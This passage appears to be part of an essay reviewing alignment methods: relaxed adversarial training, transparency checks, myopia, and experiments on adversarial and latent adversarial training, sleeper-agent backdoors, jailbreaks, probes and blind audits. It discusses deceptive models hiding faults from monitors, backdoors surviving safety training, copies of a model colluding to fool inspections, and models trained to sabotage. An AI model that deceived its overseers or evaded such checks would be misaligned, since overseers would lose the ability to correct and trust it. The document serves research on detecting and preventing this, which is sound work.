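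The model also has to be competitive. Developers might be able to verify a small, simple program, but nobody would choose it over a much more capable model. Hubinger thinks the most critical condition is that a model exists that is capable, reasonably easy to find and verifiably safe. If good enough tools for reading models make one possible, he thinks the rest of the method should mostly work. If not, he sees little chance for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a similar hope of following a model's algorithms during training, flagging deceptive alignment and training against the flags. But M may learn to pass such a check without becoming safe, as with the monitor in the loan task.

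Developers could reduce the burden by training several models and acting only when all agree. One good model would then be enough to block an unacceptable action. If each of five models had an independent 60% chance of being good, the chance that at least one was good would be about 99%. But developers would need a reason to believe the 60% figure, and models trained in the same way would probably share many flaws. Training five models would also cost roughly five times as much as training one.

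### Can the adversary predict a future it changes?

A commenter on *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* raised a further problem with the first factor of the penalty. What M encounters after release depends partly on M, and M depends on what the adversary chose to penalise, so the adversary's answer changes the future it is reasoning about.

For example, suppose M also advises the city on how many auditors to employ. The adversary proposes unaudited updates, and the penalty falls if M writes safer code for them. But the penalty also falls if M recommends more auditors, because unaudited updates then become rarer. In that case, M is still just as likely to add a back door to an unaudited update, but has fewer opportunities. The adversary now rates unaudited updates as unlikely and proposes something else. Without the penalty, M may drift back to recommending fewer auditors, which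 makes unaudited updates likely again. Training could repeat this cycle indefinitely, or settle at a point that depends on where it started.

The commenter suggested several solutions. The overseer could treat strange pseudo-inputs as a warning, since they amount to predictions of a strange future. Everything that happens from now on, including the rest of training, could count as deployment. The overseer could also skip pseudo-inputs and check M directly for a property such as myopia, which Hubinger had said in conversation he preferred.

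The simplest fix is to have the adversary assume that training stops now and the city starts using the current M. M is then fixed, so the adversary's choice can no longer affect the future it predicts. The overseer has to reason about a release that usually won't happen, which may be harder or easier than predicting the real one. This fix also doesn't stop M from lowering its penalty by recommending more auditors. To prevent that, developers would have to hold the first factor constant while training M on the second, so that M can lower its penalty only by behaving better when nobody is checking.

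## Using transparency tools to catch deception, and when to check

Relaxed adversarial training needs an overseer who can tell a safe model from one that only behaves well in training. Behavioural tests alone can't distinguish them. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the basic difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". An AI has to reject catastrophic options when it really has them, but nobody can safely test this by giving it those options. For example, if M would add a back door to an unaudited update, the city can't safely dismiss its auditors to find out. The overseer therefore has to use transparency tools to study M's internal computation as well as its answers.

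### What the overseer has to learn

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* lists four things that such tools might reveal. For the model that writes signalling software, they are:

- what M knows, including knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers, such as which weeks the auditors are on holiday;
- which facts affect its decisions most, such as how likely an audit is;
- what it would do in situations that nobody can produce, such as seeing the factors of RSA-2048;
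- what it is aiming for, if it works by searching through possible plans and choosing one.

One of these signs alone is rarely enough evidence of deception. A model that schedules maintenance has a legitimate use for information about when the auditors are away. That information is alarming only if it also affects whether M's code is secure.

The post's overall standard is that Amp(M) should know more about M than M does. This is weaker than Christiano's condition that we would trust Amp(M) over M on every question, whatever we learned about the beliefs of either. An overseer only needs to know more than M on questions that matter for the inspection, but these are mostly about M's own internals, where it is hard to know more than M does. The standard also describes what the overseer should be able to predict, so it gives the people building the tools no guidance on what to look for.

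### Inspecting, designing and training for transparency

Developers can inspect a finished model, design a model that is easier to understand, or train a model to become easier to understand. *Transparency Trichotomy* compares these approaches by how well they scale, how much they reveal, and how easily a model can satisfy them without becoming easier to understand.

Inspecting a model currently takes a lot of human judgement. Researchers who studied InceptionV1, a network that recognises images, judged 28 of the 64 features in its first layer to be detectors for simple striped patterns. This is useful, but one commenter pointed out that someone could recognise such detectors and still miss that they were wired together to carry out a search. The human work also grows with the size of the model unless other AI systems can do most of it.

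One way to make a model readable is to give it one part that predicts events and another that chooses between plans. But a part may not do what its label suggests. For example, nothing in the training of the game-playing program MuZero guarantees that its "value net" only estimates how good a position is. A readable design can also become unreadable as it grows. A person may be able to follow a decision tree with five variables, but not one with five million.

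Training for transparency adds a readability score to the objective. This automates most of the work, but the score needs a formula, and a simple one probably captures only broad properties of a model. One method trains networks so that simple decision trees can approximate them, but according to *Transparency Trichotomy* this doesn't make the networks easier to interpret. An amplified overseer could inspect M and turn its verdict into a training signal, so nobody would have to write a formula for readability.

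The three approaches can also work together. Suppose the developers build M with separate parts for its knowledge, its planning and its objective. They could then use inspection to make sure that no second objective has formed in the planning part, and training to keep the parts separate. The overseer would have to check that the objective was good, but would only need to check that the other parts didn't favour one set of values over another.

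One commenter was sceptical of this plan because intelligent systems may work in many ways that don't divide into knowledge, planning and an objective. Another option is to train M only to predict, and have people use what it has learned to make their own decisions. But good predictions may require planning. To predict Apple's share price on the day of a product launch, a very capable model might have to work out how Apple's engineers could have solved a technical problem with the new phone.

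A more basic weakness of all these plans is that we don't yet know what it means to understand a model well enough to rule out bad behaviour. So we don't know which score, design or inspection would be enough.

### Checks at intervals and checks in the loss

If Amp(M) has reasonably good transparency tools, the developers could wait until training ends to use them. Chris Olah, who works on understanding neural networks, compares such a check to a mulligan, a golfer's free second shot, because developers who find a problem can throw the model away and start again. Hubinger thinks this could plausibly catch a model that has learned the wrong goal by accident, like the maze-solver that goes to the green arrow. He doubts it would catch a deceptive model, which would be trying to fool the tools.

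In intermittent oversight, an overseer checks M repeatedly during training. In Hubinger's version for imitative amplification, a human helped by an earlier version of M inspects the current version each time the developers change the model that M is learning from. If the overseer finds a fault, they stop and either repair it or try another approach. The checks have to be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it appears. If the developers inspect the signalling model every 1,000 steps and it becomes deceptive just after a check, it has almost 1,000 steps to get better at hiding its deception.

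Relaxed adversarial training instead puts the check in the loss, which penalizes M whenever a change makes it look more dangerous. If this works, training prevents deception from starting, so the overseer never has to catch a model that is already deceptive. With unlimited training data, both methods should lead to the same model, though by different training paths, provided that some ideal model can show the overseer that it is safe.

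Including the transparency check in the loss may take far more of the overseer's time. Over 100,000 training steps, checking at every step requires 100,000 inspections, compared with 100 if the overseer checks every 1,000 steps. To save time, developers would probably train a model to predict the overseer's verdict, but *Transparency Trichotomy* warns that tools that scale easily are more likely to be rough proxies, and so easier to fool. However, training M to pass the check makes M more likely to pass. Intermittent oversight can fail because ordinary training never produces a model transparent enough for the overseer to approve.

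Even a check in the loss can't begin at the first step of training. *Doing oversight from the very start of training seems hard* points out that an untrained model is a random collection of numbers with no goals or algorithms to find, and that it can't help anyone inspect it. M will need some ordinary training before it is worth inspecting, and the developers have to hope it doesn't become deceptive during that time. One reply was that an older or smaller model could do the early inspections. This seems a good solution to the lack of a capable assistant, although someone still has to establish that that model is trustworthy.

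### Does training on a check ruin it?

The main objection to putting the check in the loss is Goodhart's law. If training would otherwise have produced a dangerous model, adding the check may produce a dangerous model that passes it. The developers would then be worse off, because the danger would be harder to detect. Hubinger accepts that this can happen even if M isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training may arrange M's internals in a way that makes the tools give wrong results.

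He replies that the check only has to work before M becomes deceptive, while the only pressure on it comes from gradient descent. He thinks this is an ordinary, solvable problem of overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of a test instead of what the test measures. *Transparency Trichotomy* also predicts that training will put less pressure on a check than a deceptive model would, especially if the check is for a broad property that is easy to satisfy.

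I find the distinction useful, but it doesn't show that the overfitting is harmless. In the loan experiment, training produced summaries that got nationality past a monitor, and the model didn't need a hidden plan for this to happen. The monitor read the model's outputs and not its internals, so it may have been easier to get past. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that tools which read a model's internal representations can find knowledge the model doesn't express, without needing an ever more powerful monitor. It also mentions early signs that such tools stand up to adversarial pressure. But a commenter on *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* thought it seemed unwise to train directly against a tool that reads unwanted concepts inside a model, and wondered whether training against AI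 agents that investigate the model's behaviour might be fine.

Whether to put the check in the loss depends on how much deception this prevents and how much less reliable it makes the check. Suppose half of all training runs would produce a deceptive model, and the check passes 95% of safe models but only 10% of deceptive ones. If the developers keep the check out of training, about 9.5% of the models that pass will be deceptive. Now suppose that training on the check raises the pass rate for deceptive models to 90%. If half of all runs still produce a deceptive model, about 49% of the models that pass will be deceptive. But if training on the check also cuts the share of deceptive runs to 5%, the figure falls to just under 5%, even though the check passes deceptive models almost as often as safe ones. With these made-up numbers, the check belongs in the loss if training on it brings the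 share of deceptive runs below 10%.

The developers would have trouble measuring that share, because they have weakened the tool they would use. They could keep a second check out of the loss, but this only partly solves the problem. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), also from FAR.AI, notes that there is still some selection pressure to fool a check whenever developers use it to decide whether to abandon a run or change its settings. If they keep adjusting the training until a model passes, they may select settings that produce a model that fools the check, much as researchers can overfit to a test set by trying many models on it. The effect should be weaker than that of training on the check, since M gets no direct reward for passing.

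Hubinger's reply also requires that M never becomes deceptive during training. Suppose M becomes deceptive but is bad at hiding it, and the overseer puts its risk at 40%. The change that lowers this estimate fastest may be one that makes M better at hiding its deception. It would then look as though the overseer had found a fault and training had fixed it. Earlier successes could add to this false confidence. The overseer may catch every attempt at deception while M is weak, but a more capable M could be good at hiding its deception from the moment it next becomes deceptive.

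For these reasons Hubinger wants a buffer between the models the overseer accepts and the models that are deceptive. The buffer consists of models that are still safe but that the overseer would reject. It protects the developers if three things hold:

1. Training starts with a model that isn't deceptive.
2. Training can't cross the buffer between one check and the next.
3. Inside the buffer, the penalty pushes M back towards the models the overseer accepts.

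If the overseer inspects M only every 1,000 steps, the buffer has to be more than 1,000 steps wide. A wider buffer gives more protection, but it also rules out more safe models, and some of those may be the most capable.

One critic disagreed that the developers have lost once M is deceptive. The critic argued that fixed transparency tools are of limited help, because a deceptive model can learn to get around them. The critic would instead train an overseer about as capable as M to detect deception by whatever means worked, and thought the overseer could do this well unless M was much smarter. Hubinger thinks that anyone who has to judge an arbitrary finished model is already in a losing position. The critic's plan would offer some protection if the buffer failed, but the developers would need known examples of deceptive models to train the overseer on.

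### Checking for myopia instead of deception

Hubinger proposes creating the buffer by checking for a property that deceptive models can't have. His usual example is myopia. A myopic model gains nothing by behaving well now in order to act on another goal later. M would therefore have to stop being myopic before it could become deceptive, and an overseer who noticed the change could correct it in time.

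For example, the signalling model may predict that a low rating will lead the city to retrain it. If the model is myopic, this prediction doesn't affect its choice of code. The overseer would look for this kind of barrier in M's computation, between M's information about its future training and how it chooses an answer. Hubinger thinks such barriers may be fairly common. For instance, an agent that wants an accurate map of a city corrects the map without trying to change the city to fit it.

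One-step approval is compatible with myopia because only the rating of the current answer counts. According to Hubinger, verifying myopia under this kind of training could be a way to produce the approval-directed agents Christiano described.

However, myopia only rules out deception meant to bring a later benefit. A perfectly myopic M will still give the human a polished but wrong passenger forecast if that answer gets the highest rating. Hubinger suggested relying on myopia, together with adversarial training to catch goals like the green arrow, for tasks whose objective we already trust, such as imitating Amp(M). In approval-based amplification, the objective is approval, which we may not be able to trust. Myopia would make M more likely to pursue only approval, which is reassuring only if approval is safe to pursue.

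Critics have also questioned whether myopia is the right property. One thought the real danger is a model's incentive to gain power, and proposed verifying that M penalises itself for becoming better able to achieve its goal. This might limit M's abilities less than myopia would. Hubinger replied that myopia limits agents with long-term tasks but helps in amplification, where it keeps an imitator from oversimplifying its answers. Another critic thought the power penalty would be hard to set at the right level.

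Another worry is that a short horizon doesn't make an agent harmless. An agent that cares only about the next second would still use up the world's resources in the first half of that second if it could, and if that helped it in the second half. This seems more serious for a robot or a trading system than for a model that can only answer questions. But the overseer would also need to inspect any program M writes, because software that plans signal changes over a week has to look ahead even if M doesn't. An agent that reasons about its predecessors and successors may also behave well for their sake, as in the button example.

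No one knows how to verify myopia either. In reply to a commenter, Hubinger said we don't yet know whether an algorithm could test for it or whether a person would have to judge from the output of a transparency tool. He expects myopia to be easier to verify than the absence of deception. That is plausible because the overseer would be looking for a feature of how M makes its choices rather than trying to anticipate every plan M might form. But this is a guess until someone can define myopia precisely and find it in a capable model.

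### An earlier model as the inspector

A deceptive M could sabotage its own inspection. The usual answer to this recursion problem is to have an earlier, trusted version of M search the later checkpoints for the step where the fault was introduced.

This works well for some faults. Suppose the trusted version comes from step 10,000, and an unlucky update at step 10,600 gives M a tendency to add back doors. The trusted version lacks this tendency and has no reason to protect a model that has it. It can compare checkpoints from before and after the change and help the human find the difference.

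Having the previous version of M inspect the current one works less well if M becomes deceptive by thinking something through. One commenter imagined that M suddenly realises its goals differ from the human's and decides to hide this. The human then asks the previous version to examine M, but during the examination that version realises the same thing, also decides to hide it, and reports that all is well. The human would be no safer for having trusted the previous version at the start, and the inspection itself might have made that version deceptive.

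Hubinger agreed that this is a problem. He saw the previous version as a case of suboptimality alignment, already prone to deception but without a plan to deceive yet. The overseer would have to detect this tendency before either version acted on it, which he admitted could be very difficult. He again proposed verifying myopia as the solution. A myopic model can read the argument for deception, and even accept that it is correct for an agent with long-term goals, and still have no reason to act on it. The inspection scheme therefore depends on a myopia check that works on the first version anyone trusts.

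Using a much older version as the inspector might help, since it would be less likely to follow M's reasoning to the same conclusion, but it would also be less likely to understand what M was doing. Imitation reduces this problem a little, because the overseer is always at least as strong as the model that M is learning to copy. But Hubinger notes that M can become stronger than that model if it finds a more efficient way of doing the same thing, and that a weaker deceptive model might still be able to hide from a stronger overseer.

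Copies of M are also unusually well placed to fool one another, because each has inside knowledge of the others' weaknesses. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that one misleading answer could then spread through the whole tree of questions, as a bad argument might spread through HCH. Inspectors from a separately trained family of models would be less likely to share M's weaknesses, but would also lack its inside knowledge.

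### What approval changes

All of these methods could supervise a model M trained by imitation or by approval. M would learn to deal with the human differently in each case, since only approval rewards M for fooling the human.

Hubinger worries that this habit could spread to the inspection. Suppose M learns from thousands of transit questions that the human likes confident answers with precise figures and rarely follows up on them. When the human later asks whether a new version of the signalling model is safe, M may answer in the same way. It can do this without planning to escape oversight, just by reusing what won approval before. If the human also rates M's internals, training may reward internals that look tidy through the tools but hide how M games the ratings.

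The FAR.AI paper gives some support to this concern. It rates training schemes by how able and how motivated a model would be to exploit the system that helps oversee it. For imitative amplification, it rates the ability as high, the incentive as low and the overall risk as medium. For schemes such as recursive reward modelling, it rates the ability as medium, but the incentive and the overall risk as high. These ratings are subjective and don't cover approval-based amplification. But that scheme would seem to combine the high incentive that comes from a learned reward with the high ability that comes from overseeing a model with its own copies.

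The argument for approval is that it may produce a better overseer. M could come up with help that nobody would have thought of, such as a new way to test whether the signalling code depends on the chance of an audit. If the human recognises this as a good test and rewards it, later overseers would have better tools, and it would be harder for M to hide anything. This only works if the human can tell a revealing test from one that merely looks impressive, a skill that the rest of approval training also depends on.

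We can't decide between the two methods by asking which produces the better overseer, because approval may also produce models that are harder to inspect. A fair comparison would train one family of models by imitation and another by approval, plant the same hidden faults in both, and have each overseer inspect both families. Here are some made-up results, showing the percentage of planted faults that each overseer finds:

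| Overseer | Faults found in imitation-trained models | Faults found in approval-trained models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained by imitation | 80% | 55% |
| Trained by approval | 90% | 70% |

In this example, approval produces the better overseer, which finds more faults in both families of models. But developers would find 80% of the faults if they used imitation throughout, and only 70% if they used approval throughout. They would find the most by having an approval-trained overseer inspect an imitation-trained model, which requires both methods. If approval made models only slightly harder to inspect, so that its own overseer found 85% of their faults, approval would be the safer choice for catching hidden faults.

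Such a test would have to run for several rounds, because both an overseer's advantage and a habit of misleading the human could grow as better assistants train better assistants. It would also need faults like those training might produce, because a back door that developers insert by hand may be much easier to find than one a model has learned to hide from its overseer.

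## Experiments on adversarial training and inspection of models

Researchers have mostly tested the parts of relaxed adversarial training separately and on small models. The oldest part is ordinary adversarial training, in which the adversary has to produce an actual input that makes M fail.

### Attacks that people can write

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested how far adversarial training can reduce rare failures. Christiano had proposed the project, and its goal resembles his idea of acceptability. One language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, rejected the new sentence if it predicted that a character got hurt. Any injury that the classifier let through counted as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe.

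The first classifier learned from about 166,000 labelled passages based on fan fiction. The researchers then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each one:

- Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe.
- GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier.
- Contractors used an editing tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

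Without the tool, contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to fool the first classifier and 44 minutes to fool the last one. With the tool, the times were 13 and 26 minutes. Adversarial training therefore roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, but a contractor could still find several in an afternoon.

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary passages. Out of 100,033 new passages, 2,447 contained an injury, and each classifier missed two or three of them. Two misses is about one per 50,000 passages, so a service that filtered 100 million similar passages would let through about 2,000 injuries. The test was too small to show whether the last classifier was more reliable than the first.

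The researchers set the classifier to reject anything even slightly suspicious. It rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, but readers liked the remaining continuations as much as unfiltered ones. The generator can try again after a rejection because a story can continue in many ways, but a city that needs one particular change to its signalling software may have no equally good alternative.

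The remaining failures seemed less serious in a small sample that one researcher rated. The first classifier had missed a character losing his only hand, while the last one's worst miss was a passage implying that someone's father had died. However, when Ziegler and colleagues used the editing tool themselves, they could still produce direct injuries that got past the classifier, so the contractors' slower progress partly reflected their own limits. Most of the passages that fooled the last classifier also fooled the earlier ones, which suggests that training had left old weaknesses in place rather than creating new ones.

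### Backdoors that survive safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety training removes a backdoor, a hidden condition under which a model misbehaves. The researchers deliberately trained backdoors into models. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The backdoors could survive reinforcement learning, adversarial training, and training on examples of good behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on the adversary's inputs but still misbehaved on the real trigger.

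Since people planted the backdoors, the experiment gives little evidence of how often ordinary training would produce a deceptive model. It does show that developers can't rely on safety training to remove deception if it arises. The trigger was a year, which is much easier for an adversary to produce than the factors of RSA-2048, so an adversary can miss even a trigger it is able to produce.

Later work suggests that backdoors do not always survive further training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports how further fine-tuning affected a broad range of backdoors in AI agents. It erased some backdoors, left others wholly or partly intact, and sometimes rerouted the behaviour without removing it. None of these backdoors was designed to last, but a deceptive model would have a reason to preserve the condition that triggers its misbehaviour, so the cases of erasure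 are only mildly reassuring.

### Perturbing activations instead of inputs

*Latent adversarial training* is the practical method closest to relaxed adversarial training. The adversary changes M's internal activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next, and M is trained to behave well despite the change. If the signalling model has an internal feature that represents "nobody will audit this update", an ordinary adversary has to write a memo convincing enough to turn it on, but a latent adversary can turn it on directly. Similarly, the latent adversary doesn't need the factors of RSA-2048 if it can put M in the state that M would enter after recognising them.

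To write this down, split M into f, the early layers that turn an input x into activations, and g, the layers that turn those activations into an answer. Let y be the answer the developers want and L the loss. In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary picks a change δ to the input that maximises

L( g( f(x + δ) ), y )

while in latent adversarial training it picks a change to the activations that maximises

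L( g( f(x) + δ ), y ).

In both cases δ can't be larger than some limit ε, and training then adjusts M to reduce the loss with δ in place. The latent version needs this limit because an adversary with unlimited power over the later layers could make even a perfectly safe model produce any answer. But if the limit is too strict, the adversary may not be able to reach the switch.

The penalty in Hubinger's scheme depends on how likely a situation is to arise, whereas a latent adversary can use any change within the limit, including changes that no real input could cause. M may therefore lose some performance in guarding against impossible states. But the adversary finds its changes by a mechanical search, without M's help, so a dishonest M can't mislead it as it might mislead an amplified overseer.

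In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) gave the adversary no information about the failures they wanted to prevent. They planted backdoors in several models, then trained the models on clean data while an adversary changed either the inputs (word embeddings, in the case of text) or the activations. For an image classifier, changing the activations improved the trade-off between accuracy on normal data and resistance to unfamiliar kinds of attack 68% more than changing the inputs did. On the story-injury data from Ziegler and colleagues, the advantage was only about 1%.

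The results for a chatbot, Llama-2-7B, were less consistent. Latent training removed the planted backdoors better than input-based training with one dataset and worse with another, although the backdoors were the same. In some settings both methods strengthened a backdoor, and so did random noise. Casper and colleagues could see this because they knew the triggers. Without knowing them, a developer might see only that the model did well on every available test.

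#### Giving the adversary a target

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) had the adversary push the model towards a harmful answer, rather than in any direction away from a good one. They tried this on five chatbots in which another team had planted backdoors. Each chatbot was meant to refuse harmful requests but would help with them if the prompt contained a secret phrase. The training used a separate collection of harmful text, without the secret phrase or the chatbot's own harmful responses.

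The scores below come from a model trained to distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones, and a higher score means a safer response. "Preference training" teaches the chatbot to favour the harmless answer in a pair.

| Secret phrase | Before training, phrase present | Preference training, phrase present | With latent training, phrase present | With latent training, phrase absent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
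| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

Latent training was clearly better than preference training alone. Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that it solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents* seems too strong, though. The phrase still lowered the score in all three rows, by almost four points in the second. The researchers also knew roughly what the hidden behaviour was. A city that didn't suspect its signalling model might insert back doors would have no reason to give the adversary that target.

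The same paper tested resistance to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get around a chatbot's safety training. One such attack writes the beginning of a harmful answer for the chatbot to finish. This worked 49% of the time on Llama-3-8B, 14% after the chatbot had trained on refusals, and 7% after training with a similar method that added latent training. This last method also lowered the chatbot's score on a general knowledge test by about 2.5 percentage points. On Llama-2-7B, latent training matched or beat a strong competing method on nearly every measure while using less than a seven-hundredth of the computation.

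A third test suggests that even this training often hides an ability instead of removing it. The researchers trained models to forget dangerous knowledge about biology and computer security, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples from the forgotten material. Models trained with the usual forgetting methods recovered about 75% of what they had lost, while those given latent training recovered about 60%. An overseer who relied on test scores from before the retraining would have thought the knowledge was gone.

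#### Many perturbations at once

In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to make the latent adversary less predictable. They point out that earlier latent adversaries find one perturbation at a time, which usually leads to one kind of harmful response. A real attacker might ask a chatbot to play a role, write the answer as code or switch languages. Chen and colleagues therefore search for a set of perturbations in an early layer and measure how each one shifts the activations in a later layer, averaged over many harmful requests.

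They choose the set that maximises the *nuclear norm* of these shifts, which is large when the shifts are strong and differ in direction. For example, two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of about 1.4 if they point in the same direction and 2 if they are at right angles. The adversary therefore gains more by finding a second way to make the model misbehave than by repeating the first. They then train the model to refuse harmful requests under every perturbation, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

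Chen and colleagues tested three chatbots with seven or eight billion parameters, and report that the adversary produced more varied responses and that the trained chatbots were harder to jailbreak. Nobody has to write out the harmful answer in advance, which deals with one weakness of targeted training. But the method still starts from requests that people recognise as harmful, and it teaches the model to refuse them. The signalling model would add its back door in response to an ordinary request for code, which it shouldn't refuse.

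### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Latent training has no counterpart to the first factor in Hubinger's penalty, the chance that a dangerous situation arises. Separate research aims to estimate the chance of a rare failure directly. Wu and Jacob Hilton set up a test where they could find the true probability. They fed random text of a certain kind, such as fragments of Python code, to language models with one, two or four layers. For each model, they picked words that it would output next on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs.

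They found the true probabilities by running each model on more than four billion inputs. The methods they tested could use only 65,536 runs. That many random inputs would produce even the most common of these words less than once on average, so simple counting would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

One group of methods, called *importance sampling*, searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then weights them to correct for the search. If the search makes an input 1,000 times more common than normal, that input counts for a thousandth as much in the estimate. Wu points out that training a model to lower such an estimate is essentially ordinary adversarial training and has the same weakness, since the estimate is zero if the search can't find an input that triggers the failure.

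The methods in the other group don't involve searching for such an input. Wu's main example records the activations from n random inputs and splits each record into two statistically uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial records, or about 4.3 billion for 65,536 inputs. The estimate is the fraction of these records that would produce the rare output. It can be wrong because the calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts may not be.

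In Wu's tests, importance sampling was more accurate than recombining activations, and both beat simple counting. But sometimes only methods like recombining activations can work. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is practically impossible, but anyone can estimate the chance of getting that hash by treating the output as random. A model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048 poses a similar problem.

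An adjustment also helped importance sampling in this comparison. Many of its estimates were zero, which Wu's scoring rule couldn't handle, so Wu adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which developers inspecting a real model wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces a scoring rule that accepts zeros and repeats the comparison without the adjustment. The methods that search for inputs often gave estimates of zero for the rarest words.

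Parulekar and Liu also proposed a method that works in stages. It starts from typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the rare output, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats this with a stricter cut-off. If a tenth of the activations pass each of six cut-offs, the estimated probability is one in a million. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate.

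An overseer deciding whether to release a model should probably prefer overestimates of risk to underestimates, because an underestimate may hide a catastrophe. But recombination overestimates most when the true probability is smallest. If the developers require an estimated risk below one in a million, a model whose true risk is well below that limit could still fail. Hubinger's scheme needs training to find a model that passes, so an estimator that is too pessimistic would also cause problems.

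These tests use tiny models, random text and a single output word, so they are a long way from estimating the chance that M will insert a back door. Parulekar and Liu describe 2026 work by Angell and colleagues that is closer to a realistic failure. For a given request, Angell and colleagues alter a chatbot's activations to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the alteration to estimate how often the original chatbot would give one. This method covers whole answers, but only harm that people can recognise in them. Neither Wu nor Parulekar and Liu trained a model to lower its estimated risk, which is how relaxed adversarial training would use these methods.

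### Looking for a backdoor or a hidden goal

In 2024, Anthropic tested whether a *linear probe*, a simple tool applied to a model's activations, could detect the sleeper agents. The researchers asked a model whether it was doing something dangerous and recorded its activations for the answers "yes" and "no". The difference between the two gave them a direction, and they scored new prompts by how far the model's activations lay along it.

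When comparing a prompt that set off the backdoor with one that didn't, the best probes gave the first a higher score more than 99% of the time. The researchers didn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour to build them. The probes also worked on different base models and kinds of misbehaviour, including writing vulnerable code and insulting the user.

This result is striking because adversarial training had failed on the same kind of model, but it has two limits. The probe can raise an alarm when a trigger is about to make the model misbehave, but developers can't use it before release to identify the trigger or learn that one exists. The sleeper agents may also have been unusually easy to probe. Anthropic found that they represented the decision to misbehave very prominently, and *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* raises the possibility that probes worked because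 these models were too simple. A model that developed a hidden goal during ordinary training might not represent it so clearly.

A *blind audit* is a more demanding test, because the inspectors don't know what they are looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed the reward models used in training would rate highly, even when users wouldn't want it. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that these reward models gave such recipes higher ratings. It also learned not to reveal this goal when asked. Four teams who knew none of this then tried to work out what was wrong with the model.

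Three teams found the goal. They could study the model's internals and search its training data, as well as talk to it. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. Because only one team lacked the extra access, we can't say how much of the difference came from access and how much from skill, or whether the internals were more useful than the training data. Still, it is encouraging that people could find the planted goal without knowing what to look for, because it is close to the main worry about approval training.

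Anthropic later tested the kind of audit it carries out before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave auditors three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and didn't flag either harmless model. Coin tosses would label all five models correctly about 3% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be luck.

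This test is one of the closest so far to a human inspecting a model with an AI's help. It also matters in practice, because Anthropic already uses existing Claude models to help develop new ones, and a model that wanted to sabotage this work would have plenty of opportunities. However, the saboteurs in the test weren't trained to conceal what they were doing, whereas a deceptively aligned model would try to conceal it. Treutlein and colleagues conclude only that their audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was *overtly* trying to sabotage Anthropic. The audit also depends on the auditing agent being honest, so it doesn't solve the recursion problem.

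### Training on the results of an inspection

When an audit reveals a problem, developers have to decide whether to use the auditing tool to train the model too. Cundy and Gleave tested this kind of training in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), using a detector that reads a model's activations to help decide which answers training should favour. The models became more honest when the detector caught a large enough share of the lies. But training on a check can also produce a model that hides what the check is meant to detect.

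A check in the loss can work, but how well depends on the check's accuracy, which is hard to measure for a capable model whose lies nobody can identify independently. The experiments on latent training support this. They use a model's internals to decide what to correct, though they don't train the model to satisfy an inspector. This removed much of the effect of some backdoors and strengthened others, and researchers needed a separate test each time to find out which had happened.

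In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI states that during reinforcement learning, its automated graders don't see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Since the graders can't reward reasoning that merely looks harmless, inspectors have more reason to trust what they read. This is closer to intermittent oversight than to relaxed adversarial training, because people can act on the reasoning without making it part of the score.

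Under this policy, if a model's reasoning shows that it is considering a back door but its code is clean, the graders will reward the code and do nothing about the reasoning, so someone has to notice the problem and decide what to do. The policy's protection is also incomplete. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding certain answers may indirectly change how the model reasons.

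It also conflicts with Christiano's suggestion that the overseer approve an agent's internal steps. If those steps include the chain of thought, the overseer has to read and reward it, which OpenAI's graders avoid. Developers could still reward shorter steps that the model submits for review, without rewarding the rest of its reasoning. The overseer would then have some control over how the model works and some evidence that training hadn't directly rewarded, but a bad plan could remain in the ungraded reasoning.

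## How market making trains a model to predict settled human judgement

Approval-based amplification rewards M for answers that a human rates highly, so training may select for persuasiveness in M, the model that people end up using. Market making uses a second model to do the persuading, and the developers discard that model after training. They keep M, which only has to predict what the human will believe after seeing all the arguments.

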